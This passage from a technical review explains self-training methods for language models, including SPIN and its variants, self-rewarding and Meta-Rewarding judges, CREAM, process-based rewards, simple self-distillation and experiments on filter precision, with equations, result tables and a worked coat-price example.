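SPIN therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to distinguish its own text from that of ChatGPT, a stronger commercial model, and to write more like ChatGPT. Part of the gain may be distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs. The starting model had already learned to imitate the same answers through SFT, so SPIN added no new text from ChatGPT, but the model may still have learned more from the existing text.

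The sample outputs fit this reading. When asked about economic growth in the English town of Horsham, the model after three rounds opened with ChatGPT's usual disclaimer about lacking recent data, then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a 2019 report. The reference answer had the same disclaimer but gave no figures and pointed the reader to official statistics. The model had learned to repeat the disclaimer more reliably than to be cautious. A run with reference answers from people, or from a model no stronger than the one in training, would help separate distillation from the effect of the method, but Chen and colleagues didn't report one.

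### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits how well the model can perform. In the ideal case, training ends when the model's answers match those in the dataset in kind and quality. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the goal as recovering a "demonstration-level policy", a model as good as its examples. Rejection sampling doesn't have this limit, since a filter can keep answers better than any in the dataset.

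With unlimited data and perfect training, SFT and SPIN would produce the same model, because both losses are lowest when the model matches the reference distribution. Any advantage of SPIN must therefore come from how it behaves when data are limited or training is imperfect.

Overshooting at low $\lambda$ can take the model past the ceiling. If B is the correct answer in the earlier example, the reference answers are right 80% of the time, but an exact round with $\lambda=0.1$ makes the model almost always right. Overshooting would also exaggerate length, disclaimers or any other trait that sets the reference answers apart, so it is not a dependable way to exceed the ceiling.

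### Repairs to an unstable loop

Later researchers often found that SPIN's scores peaked and then fell. One remedy is to vary or average the models that write the rejected answers. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the official SPIN code already does something similar by mixing answers from the two previous models. They tested this in their own variant on the 2-billion-parameter gemma-2b, where the leaderboard average after three rounds was 47.60 with the mixture and 46.69 without it.

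Their variant, regularized SPIN, also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. This replaces the frozen copy with a blend proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. They used $\alpha=0.95$ because values below 0.8 kept the model so close to its starting point that it hardly improved. The blend helped on some MT-Bench categories, mainly humanities and science, so the benefit looks modest.

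Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) generate the rejected answer differently in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (SAPO). They cut up to 256 consecutive tokens from the reference answer, have a running average of recent models rewrite them, and put the remaining text back. Each new pair goes into a store of 2,000 pairs that training samples continually, so the model doesn't have to answer the whole dataset before training can start.

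With a DPO loss on Mistral-7B, SAPO averaged 64.68 on the leaderboard and SPIN 64.57. With ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, SPIN scored 59.51, below the starting model's 60.84, while SAPO reached 65.07. In tests on Llama-3-8B, SAPO's partial rewriting mattered less than the source of its answers. Rewriting whole answers lowered its average from 67.36 to 67.18, whereas taking answers directly from the latest model lowered it to 65.97.

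Other repairs change the loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, attribute SPIN's instability to its use of the gap between two answers. They point out that when the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the gap is zero whatever the parameters are, so the pair provides no training signal. But long answers seldom match word for word. If the distributions of model and reference answers match while individual answers differ, the loss still has a definite minimum at the current model, as the symmetry argument shows.

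They also observed a more concrete problem. During SPIN training, the reference answers became *less* likely relative to the old model, and the gap grew only because the model's own answers fell faster. SPACE therefore scores each answer separately:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-s(y')\big).$$

This loss reaches its exact minimum when the new model's distribution matches the reference distribution, whatever the old model was. Starting from Mistral-7B, which averaged 48.42 on ten tests, SPIN peaked at 49.33 in the third round and fell to 48.57 by the fifth. SPACE improved every round and reached 52.43.

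T-SPIN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer $y_0$, which the original model wrote before any self-play. With their default settings, the loss after the first round is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)-0.1\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\right).$$

The second term rewards progress since the start, so it still guides training when the latest answers are close to the reference answers. The loss also doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. SPIN uses one to reward a reference answer for becoming relatively more likely than before, which can leave it less likely than the model's own answer. For example, if the reference answer's probability doubles from one in a million while that of the model's own answer halves from one in a hundred, SPIN's loss improves but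 the model still strongly favours its own answer. In the second round of SPIN, nearly half of the training samples showed this mismatch.

However, dropping the frozen copy removes T-SPIN's stopping guarantee. By the same symmetry argument, once the old model matches the reference distribution, the main term is lowest when all answers are equally likely. In the experiments, T-SPIN's average score on ten tests still rose in every round, from 39.75 to 43.47 over five rounds. SPIN's average peaked at 41.14 in the third round and ended at 40.62.

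### Comparisons with plain SFT

SPIN is worth the extra computation only if more SFT can't produce the same gains, and later results cast doubt on that. Starting from zephyr-7b-sft-full, Wang and colleagues found that SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat examples raised the average on their ten tests from 38.56% to 42.01%, and GSM8K from 25.85% to 42.25%. Chen and colleagues had found that one more epoch on the same data made the model slightly worse. The starting models may not have been identical, since the maintainers updated zephyr-7b-sft-full after the original SPIN experiments, and the SFT settings may also have differed. Either way, the data alone doesn't seem to explain the weak SFT baseline in the original paper.

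T-SPIN reached 42.56% after two rounds with only 50,000 reference answers, a quarter as many as the best SFT run used. Its 0.55-point lead over that run comes entirely from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. On the other nine tests, the SFT run was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, although T-SPIN overtook it there by the fifth round. With the same 50,000 examples, SFT scored 40.65%, about two points below T-SPIN and roughly level with ordinary SPIN.

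Li and colleagues compared the methods on newer models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples, and repeated the runs with five random seeds. Their fix, SPIF, gives $s(y)$ a fixed positive target for reference answers and a fixed negative target for the model's answers, so that neither value can grow without limit. The table shows averages over their four tests, with SPIN and SPIF after three rounds.

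| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

After three rounds, SPIN scored within 0.2 points of SFT on every model. SPIF beat SFT on all three models, but its lead shrank from 1.8 points on the smallest to 0.7 on the largest.

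## Self-rewarding: the model judges its own answers

SPIN can train only on prompts that come with a reference answer. Self-rewarding removes this limit by having the model score its own answers and using those scores to choose which answers to prefer. These preference labels are only as reliable as the model's judgment. Yuan and colleagues tried this on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

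### Teaching the model to judge

Llama 2 70B had been trained only to continue text, so Yuan and colleagues first had to teach it to answer requests and to judge answers. They used human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several replies to the same prompt and ranked them. To teach the model to answer, they used 3,200 opening prompts in English, each with its top-ranked reply.

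Each judging example needed a brief explanation followed by a score out of 5, but the dataset contained only human rankings. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 replies wrote the missing explanations and scores. The researchers kept the judgments whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human rankings, then removed some of the many examples with a score of 4, which left 1,630. This is rejection-sampling self-training applied to judgments, with the human rankings as the answer key.

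SFT on both sets produced the starting model. Training on the judging examples didn't noticeably change the quality of its answers. When GPT-4 compared them with answers from a model trained without those examples, it preferred the starting model's answers 30.5% of the time and the other model's 30.9% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

The judging prompt tells the model to add one point for each of these criteria:

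1. The answer is relevant, even if it is incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the request.
3. It answers the basic elements of the request in a useful way.
4. It reads as a clear, well-organised reply from an AI assistant.
5. It fits the request perfectly, shows expert knowledge and includes nothing superfluous.

No criterion mentions correctness, so a wrong answer loses points only if the model detects the mistake and rates the answer as less useful or less expert because of it.

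### One round of self-rewarding

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. Automatic filters remove near-copies.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the developer averages the scores. A single score can change from one attempt to the next, and averaging also makes exact ties rarer.
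4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the developer drops the pair.
5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, and the result starts the next round.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues call the starting model "iteration 1", so their "iteration 3" has been through only two rounds of self-rewarding.

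The human rankings were probably the loop's most important outside input, because they determined which judgments the model learned to imitate. The loop produced far fewer usable pairs without the judging examples.

The prompts from Llama 2-Chat look easier to replace. Yuan and colleagues used them to save time, and when they asked their own models to write prompts, the models produced new ones in all 30 trials. The later models also tended to answer the prompts they wrote, so the output would have needed some cleanup.

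Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers from the model being trained, using 253 validation prompts. These comparisons gave the model no new text to learn from, but they could keep a bad stretch of training from carrying over into the next round. Yuan and colleagues didn't report a run without them, so their effect is unknown.

### The original results

The table shows the raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, the MT-Bench score out of 10, and accuracy on three standard tests. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and Natural Questions has factual questions people typed into Google.

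| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without judging examples | – | 6.85 | 50.72 | 55.97 | 34.35 |
| Starting model | 9.94% | 6.78 | 60.27 | 57.51 | 35.48 |
| After round 1 | 15.38% | 7.01 | 59.29 | 54.51 | 33.07 |
| After round 2 | 20.44% | 7.25 | 57.70 | 53.13 | 31.86 |

The final win rate was higher than Claude 2's (17.19%) and that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). The gain may partly reflect longer answers. It also depended on using rejected answers, since SFT on top-scoring answers alone brought no improvement.

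Direct comparisons between the models showed the same trend. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers to 256 prompts in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The model after round 1 won 55.5% of its comparisons with the starting model and lost 11.7%. The model after round 2 won 47.7% of its comparisons with the round 1 model and lost 12.5%.

Yuan and colleagues then checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones on 50 prompts. Three people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority decided. The self-rewarding models' advantage over the SFT baseline grew with each round, as it had when GPT-4 was the judge. But the sample was small, and the judges were the paper's own authors, who may sometimes have recognised the later models by their longer answers.

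The model improved little at mathematics. On AlpacaEval, its win rate for mathematics and logical reasoning didn't rise. On MT-Bench, its combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, but its score for reasoning alone ended at 4.80, below the SFT baseline's 5.30.

Accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.8 points on seven of nine standard benchmarks between the starting model and the final one. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, and suggest that scores fell because the Open Assistant prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. The model's scoring of its own answers may also have contributed, because a model that can't detect a calculation error can't favor answers that avoid it.

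### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

In the original loop, the model is trained to judge only at the start, so any later improvement in its judging is a side effect of learning to answer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added training on preference pairs made of judgments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the original judging examples and reused 20,000 of the prompts from Llama 2-Chat, so this loop relied on much of the same outside help.

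In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scores every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the developer picks the answer whose scores vary most, because the judgments of that answer are the least certain. The model then compares those judgments two at a time, in both orders, and chooses which is more accurate. An Elo calculation, the method used to rate chess players, converts these choices into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair, and the developer uses DPO to train the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

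Wu and colleagues also changed how they select answers, to stop the answers from getting longer. They treat answers as equally good if their scores are within a fraction $\rho$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, measured from the highest, and choose the shortest. Similarly, they reject the longest of the answers with scores close to the lowest.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Both versions use the length rule, so the main difference between them is the judge's training.

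| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained 10 points and Meta-Rewarding gained 14. Most of the four-point difference appeared in the last round, even though the judge received no direct training in rounds 3 and 4. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Training the judge probably helped, but these results don't reliably show how much.

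It also created a new bias towards higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the model initially picked the higher-scoring one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. The judge learned to give higher scores, raising its average from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The model also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first, which Wu and colleagues say hindered further improvement in round 3.

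### CREAM: weakening uncertain labels

Two answers to an easy prompt may be equally good, but self-rewarding still marks one as chosen and the other as rejected if their scores differ at all. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that the model learns these arbitrary preferences with too much confidence, and that the errors build up over rounds. Their method weakens the labels when the current model and the previous round's model rank the answers differently.

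They also dropped the judging prompt, which worked poorly on models with about 7 billion parameters. Instead, they scored each answer by the log-ratio $s(y)$ from DPO, with the original model as the frozen copy. The highest-ranked answer is the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor since training began.

The model writes five answers to each prompt, which can be paired in ten ways. If the current and previous models agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. Averaging over all prompts gives a consistency rate $C$ for the round. The loss on a preference pair is then

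$$C\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w),$$

where the second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider margin between the two answers. This loss is instead lowest at a finite margin:

$$\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,] = \log\frac{C}{1-C}.$$

The target is $\log 4$ when $C=0.8$. It falls to zero when $C=0.5$, so the loss no longer favours either answer. Because $C$ is an average for the whole round, the method softens every label by the same amount, however doubtful the pair.

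Wang and colleagues tested two rounds on Llama-3 and Llama-2. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Self-rewarding | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Softened labels, with $C$ set by hand | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |

Self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by more than nine points. Softening the labels prevented this drop, and a hand-picked value of the consistency $C$ worked almost as well as the measured one. On Llama-3, measuring $C$ made more of a difference. The drop on Llama-2 isn't direct evidence about the method of Yuan and colleagues, because the self-rewarding baseline here also used log-ratios instead of a judging prompt.

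Agreement between two versions of a model is a limited check on its labels. The versions share most of their training, so they can easily produce the same wrong label.

### Process-based self-rewarding: judging single steps

Self-rewarding gives a whole mathematical solution a single score, even though a long solution may be wrong in only one line. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model compare individual steps instead. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o as the judge, comparisons of two steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, while scores for whole solutions agreed 32% of the time. Part of the gap arises because two judges are less likely to agree by chance on a score than on which of two steps is better.

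At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a preference pair. The model adds the winner to the solution and continues from there. DPO then works as usual, except that it compares the probabilities of two steps, given the problem and the steps so far.

The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests before and after three rounds.

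| Model and method | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary self-rewarding | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, process-based | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, ordinary self-rewarding | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, process-based | 55.9 | 60.6 |

These averages depend heavily on two small competition tests, AIME 2024 with 30 questions and AMC 2023 with 40. On those tests, eight more correct answers account for about four fifths of the larger model's gain from process-based training, and three fewer correct answers account for all of its loss under ordinary self-rewarding. The much larger MATH test gives firmer evidence of improvement for the smaller model, which gained 3.8 points with step-by-step judging and 1.2 without it. The larger model gained only 1.0 point on MATH with step-by-step judging and lost 0.3 under ordinary self-rewarding.

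The method also needs more outside help than the original. OpenAI's o1 model divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. Zhang and colleagues made about 4,200 judging examples by training a reward model on human labels of individual steps, using it to select pairs of steps, and having o1 write the judgments. They kept a judgment only if it agreed with the reward model. SFT on both sets of data raised the smaller model's average from 36.1 to 51.3, a gain more than three times as large as that from the self-rewarding rounds that followed.

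### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the prompt is "A shop raises the price of a £50 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now?" The correct answer is £48, because the price rises to £60 and then falls by £12. The model writes four answers and scores each one three times.

| | Answer | Correct? | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The price rises to £60. A fifth of that is £12, so the coat costs £48. | Yes | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
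| B | A 20% rise followed by a 20% cut cancels out, because the two percentages are equal. The coat is therefore back at its original price of £50. | No | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| C | £48. | Yes | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |
| D | The price rises by £10 to £60. Taking off 20 leaves £40. | No | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The scores are invented, but a self-judge can easily accept an answer like B. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, judge its own answers to GSM8K problems. Before any self-training, the model accepted 65% of its wrong answers. Zhou had kept it from writing out its reasoning, which limited its accuracy to about 21%.

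For SPIN, let R be the reference answer: "After the rise, the coat costs 50 × 1.2 = £60. After the cut, it costs 60 × 0.8 = £48." The three methods then produce this training data:

| Method | Training data | Answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, if it samples four answers | Two SFT examples: the prompt with A, and the prompt with C | B, D |
| SPIN, if its one sample is A | One pair: R chosen, A rejected | B, C, D |
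| Self-rewarding | One pair: B chosen, C rejected | A, D |

STaR keeps both correct answers, including C, which has no reasoning to learn from. In the original version by Zelikman and colleagues, the model gives a single answer. If that answer were B, the model would write a new solution with £48 as a hint, and that solution would become the training example if it reached £48.

SPIN marks A as rejected even though A is correct, because SPIN never checks the model's answer. R and A contain the same calculation, so the model mostly learns differences in wording from this pair. If the model had written B instead, training would have favoured the correct calculation over the mistake.

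Here, self-rewarding trains the model to favour B, which is wrong, over C, which is correct, and leaves the best solution, A, unused. If B had averaged less than 4, the model would have been trained to favour A over C instead. Since A and C are both correct, that pair would have taught it to show its working.

The length rule from Meta-Rewarding happens to fix this pair. With $\rho=0.4$, the value in the final round, answers scoring at least 3.73 count as equally good, so the rule chooses A, which is shorter than B. Answers scoring at most 3.27 count as equally bad, so it rejects D, which is longer than C. The new pair is right, but only because B, the wrong answer near the top, is longer than A.

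## What filtering adds to training on one's own outputs

The natural control for a filter is a run that trains on the model's answers without selecting any. In theory, such a run should achieve nothing. If the answers come straight from the model's own distribution, the average SFT update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0,$$

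because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. This is the policy gradient behind STaR with a reward of 1 for every answer, right or wrong. Each update still moves the model a little, but the movements have no preferred direction.

### Training on unchecked code

The argument no longer applies if the developer changes how the model samples. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems at an altered temperature, usually also excluding unlikely tokens, and fine-tuned the model on the results. They removed empty answers and single-line stubs but never ran the programs, so a wrong solution was as likely to enter the training data as a correct one.

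They tested the method, which they call simple self-distillation, on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Version 6 has 131 problems and version 5 has 374. The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Version 6 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
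| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

All six models improved on both editions, though some of the gains are small. The two largest gains came from the models sampled at a temperature of 1.6, but both are Qwen "instruct" models, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the temperature and how much to the model.

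Adjusting the original model's temperature did not match the gain from training when Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Across a range of temperatures, its version 6 score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. Training also raised the model's pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in pass@1, so it wasn't just producing its most common solution more often.

Outside contest programming, the smaller models lost some ability and the 30-billion-parameter models changed little. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME, often because it replied with a block of code instead of a number.

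### Why the sampling settings matter

Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and those below 1 sharpen it. Truncation then rules out unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

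Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the variable name that a formula requires. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because they begin different workable solutions. A low temperature keeps the model accurate at locks but makes it take the same branch each time it reaches a given fork. A high temperature lets it try different branches but produces errors at locks.

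Suppose that at a lock, the right token has a probability of 96% and four wrong ones have 1% each, while at a fork, three good tokens have 45%, 30% and 21% and four bad ones have 1% each. With the settings used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct (a temperature of 1.6, top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.8), only the right token survives at the lock, so the training data always contains it there. At the fork, only the three good tokens survive, with slightly more even probabilities of 42%, 32% and 26%.

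The SFT loss at a single position shows these effects separately. Let $S$ be the set of surviving tokens, $q$ their probabilities in the training data, and $K_\theta$ the total probability that the model in training gives to $S$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log K_\theta+(1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\big)+T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\theta,T}(\cdot\mid S)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

The term $-\log K_\theta$ falls as the model moves probability onto the surviving tokens. $H_{1/T}$ is a Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. Its coefficient is negative when $T$ exceeds 1, so training spreads the probability more evenly. The last variable term measures the distance between $q$ and the model's probabilities within $S$ at temperature $T$, and keeps those probabilities close to their original values. With $T=1$ and no truncation, the loss is already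 at its minimum when training begins.

Raising the temperature of the original model would also flatten the distribution at forks, where several tokens are plausible, but it would make wrong tokens more likely at locks, where only one token is right. After training, the wrong tokens at locks have little probability left, so the developer can use a higher temperature more safely.

Shorter runs support part of this account, since the best run with truncation reached 49.7%, higher than any run without it. In a harsher test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation, and about 62% of the answers contained no usable code. Training on these answers still raised the score from 42.4% to 48.1%, so correct programs can't be the main source of the gain in this case.

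The harsher test also poses a problem for the theory. A model that learned to reproduce untruncated samples perfectly would behave exactly like the original model at twice the temperature, yet the trained model beat the original's best score in the temperature sweep by 4.6 points. Either the sweep did not reach the equivalent temperature, or imperfect training helped in a way the theory omits. The 48.1% score is also somewhat inflated because it is the best result across many checkpoints and temperatures on the same 131 problems.

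Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in an outside test. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, they used simple self-distillation as a baseline for models that repair real software projects. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with no truncation, a setting where the average update should be zero, but Qwen3.5-4B still rose from 44.2% to 47.0% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards attempts for passing tests, reached 48.0%.

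The 2.8-point gain is only 14 tasks, so it may be due to chance. It could also come from end-of-turn tokens that the surrounding software inserted into the training data, since the zero-update argument covers only tokens the model sampled itself.

### Varying the share of correct answers

Unfiltered training can therefore help, but its success doesn't show what a filter would add. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* by varying the filter's precision (the share of admitted answers that are correct) while keeping the number of answers fixed.

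The researchers started with Qwen3-4B after light SFT on 300 introductory programming problems from APPS, at which point it solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. They sampled its answers to other problems, ran each program against the tests, and built training sets of 1,300 answers with different proportions of right and wrong ones. All the sets covered the same problems and used the same human-written solutions alongside the model's answers. The table shows average gains over 23 training runs, next to the gains expected if they were proportional to precision.

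| Precision | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The measured gains follow the straight line closely. As a rough guide to unfiltered data, about 20% of this model's answers would be correct. On the same line, that would give about a fifth of the full gain, so filtering would account for the other four fifths. The real figure could well differ, because an unfiltered set would also contain wrong answers to problems that the model never solves.

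Properties of an answer other than correctness also matter. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared three filters that each kept 1,300 answers. Two of them kept only programs that failed at least one test, so their precision was zero. "Coverage" here means pass@8.

| Training data | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Programs that pass every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
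| Programs that pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Programs with valid syntax that fail at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Training on programs that were only partly correct still raised pass@1 by about two points. Filtering only for valid syntax did not raise pass@1, and it lowered coverage. The gain from fully correct programs is smaller than in the precision experiment because Zhou and colleagues chose the correct answers differently.

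### Rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones

A filter can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and accepting wrong ones did much more harm in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They sampled 48 answers per problem and built training sets of 944 answers, with the same number for each problem in every set. When they hid three quarters of the correct answers and filled the set from the rest, pass@1 changed by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced a quarter of the set with wrong answers, pass@1 fell by 1.58 points.

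Replacing correct answers with wrong ones both adds wrong answers and removes correct ones, so a further experiment separated the two effects. All differences are relative to a set of 944 correct answers.

| Training set | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|
| 708 correct answers, with 236 repeated | +0.40 |
| 708 correct answers alone | −0.91 |
| 708 correct answers and 236 wrong ones | −2.17 |

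Only the drop in the last row is clearly larger than chance would explain. Replacing correct answers with wrong ones hurt the model more than removing the correct answers did, probably because SFT trains the model to imitate the wrong answers too.

Rejecting correct answers does little harm only while enough of them remain. In this experiment, every problem kept its full number of training examples, but a filter that rejected all the correct answers to a difficult problem would remove that problem from the training data.

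Rejecting a correct answer also does more harm when the filter supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, the rejected answer gets a low reward, so training makes it less likely instead of just leaving it out. When Zhou and colleagues used GRPO with a checker that rejected a quarter of correct answers, 60.8% of the model's attempts during training were actually correct, compared with 69.6% with an accurate checker. With a checker that accepted a quarter of wrong answers, the figure was 62.9%. The test scores were too noisy to show which kind of error did more harm.

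Sampling more answers doesn't make up for a loose filter. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points with the filter that required every test to pass, even though the training set stayed the same size. The same increase added 0.31 points with the filter that accepted partly correct programs, which could be chance. The stricter filter with 8 samples beat the looser one with 32 by 1.78 points.

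### Teaching a model to build games

Zhou and colleagues tried the same approach on a task where most attempts fail completely. A model had to write a whole game for the Godot engine, including its scripts, scenes and settings, from a one-paragraph brief. A syntax error in one script could stop the game from loading properly.

The experiment began with Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on 111 finished projects from ten kinds of game. In each round, the model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 training briefs. The filter opened each project in the game engine and accepted it only if it started without errors. Up to two accepted projects per brief were added to the original 111, and a fresh copy of the base model was trained on the combined set. The test used 25 briefs from four kinds of game absent from the training data.

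| Model | Test projects that start without errors |
|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% |
| After round 1 | 13.6% |
| After round 2 | 30.9% |
| After round 3 | 42.2% |
| Round 1 with a lenient filter | 8.6% |
| Round 1 with repeated original projects | 5.6% |

The lenient filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit, and ignored syntax errors. It accepted 887 of the starting model's 888 attempts, of which 73 passed the strict check. Each filter supplied 67 projects for training, but 54 of the lenient filter's were broken. Loosening the filter removed the entire gain from the first round.

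In the last row, 67 copies of original projects replaced the model's own, and the result was worse than with no self-training. The model's working projects must therefore have added something that repetition didn't, probably variety. Eight of them were enough to raise the score to 11.3%.

The later rounds had more projects to train on, 123 and then 186, and the projects were also better. When Zhou and colleagues trained on 67 projects from a later model instead of the starting one, the score reached 22.4%, compared with 13.6% in the ordinary first round. Three repetitions of the whole loop with different random seeds averaged 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7% after the three rounds, so the improvement wasn't due to a lucky seed.

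A judge model that played no part in training read each brief and the project's code to assess whether the game matched the request. By its count, the number of projects per 100 attempts that both started and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4, nearly a threefold increase. The loop's filter checked whether projects started, and the number that did rose more, almost fivefold.

### Using the model as the filter

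Software tests and game engines can check outputs reliably, but many tasks have no such check. A model can usefully filter its own answers only if it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) were early to demonstrate such a filter, in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, though they applied it to text that people had written. They took 502,133 passages from the web and had a fine-tuned LLaMA model write an instruction that each passage could answer. A model fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples then scored every pair out of 5. A cut-off of 4 left 195,043 pairs, and 4.5 left 41,821.

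Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered pairs didn't improve it, however many they added. With filtered pairs, performance rose steadily as the set grew. The scoring model's precision against an expert's labels wasn't very high, but its selections still made better training data. People wrote the answers in these pairs, so the experiment shows that a model can pick out useful examples but doesn't test whether it can judge its own writing.

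Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3 models write the answers as well. The questions covered mathematics, science and programming, and the researchers discarded the answers that came with them. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and checked every one in three stages:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question.
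2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It decided whether the solution was complete and correct.

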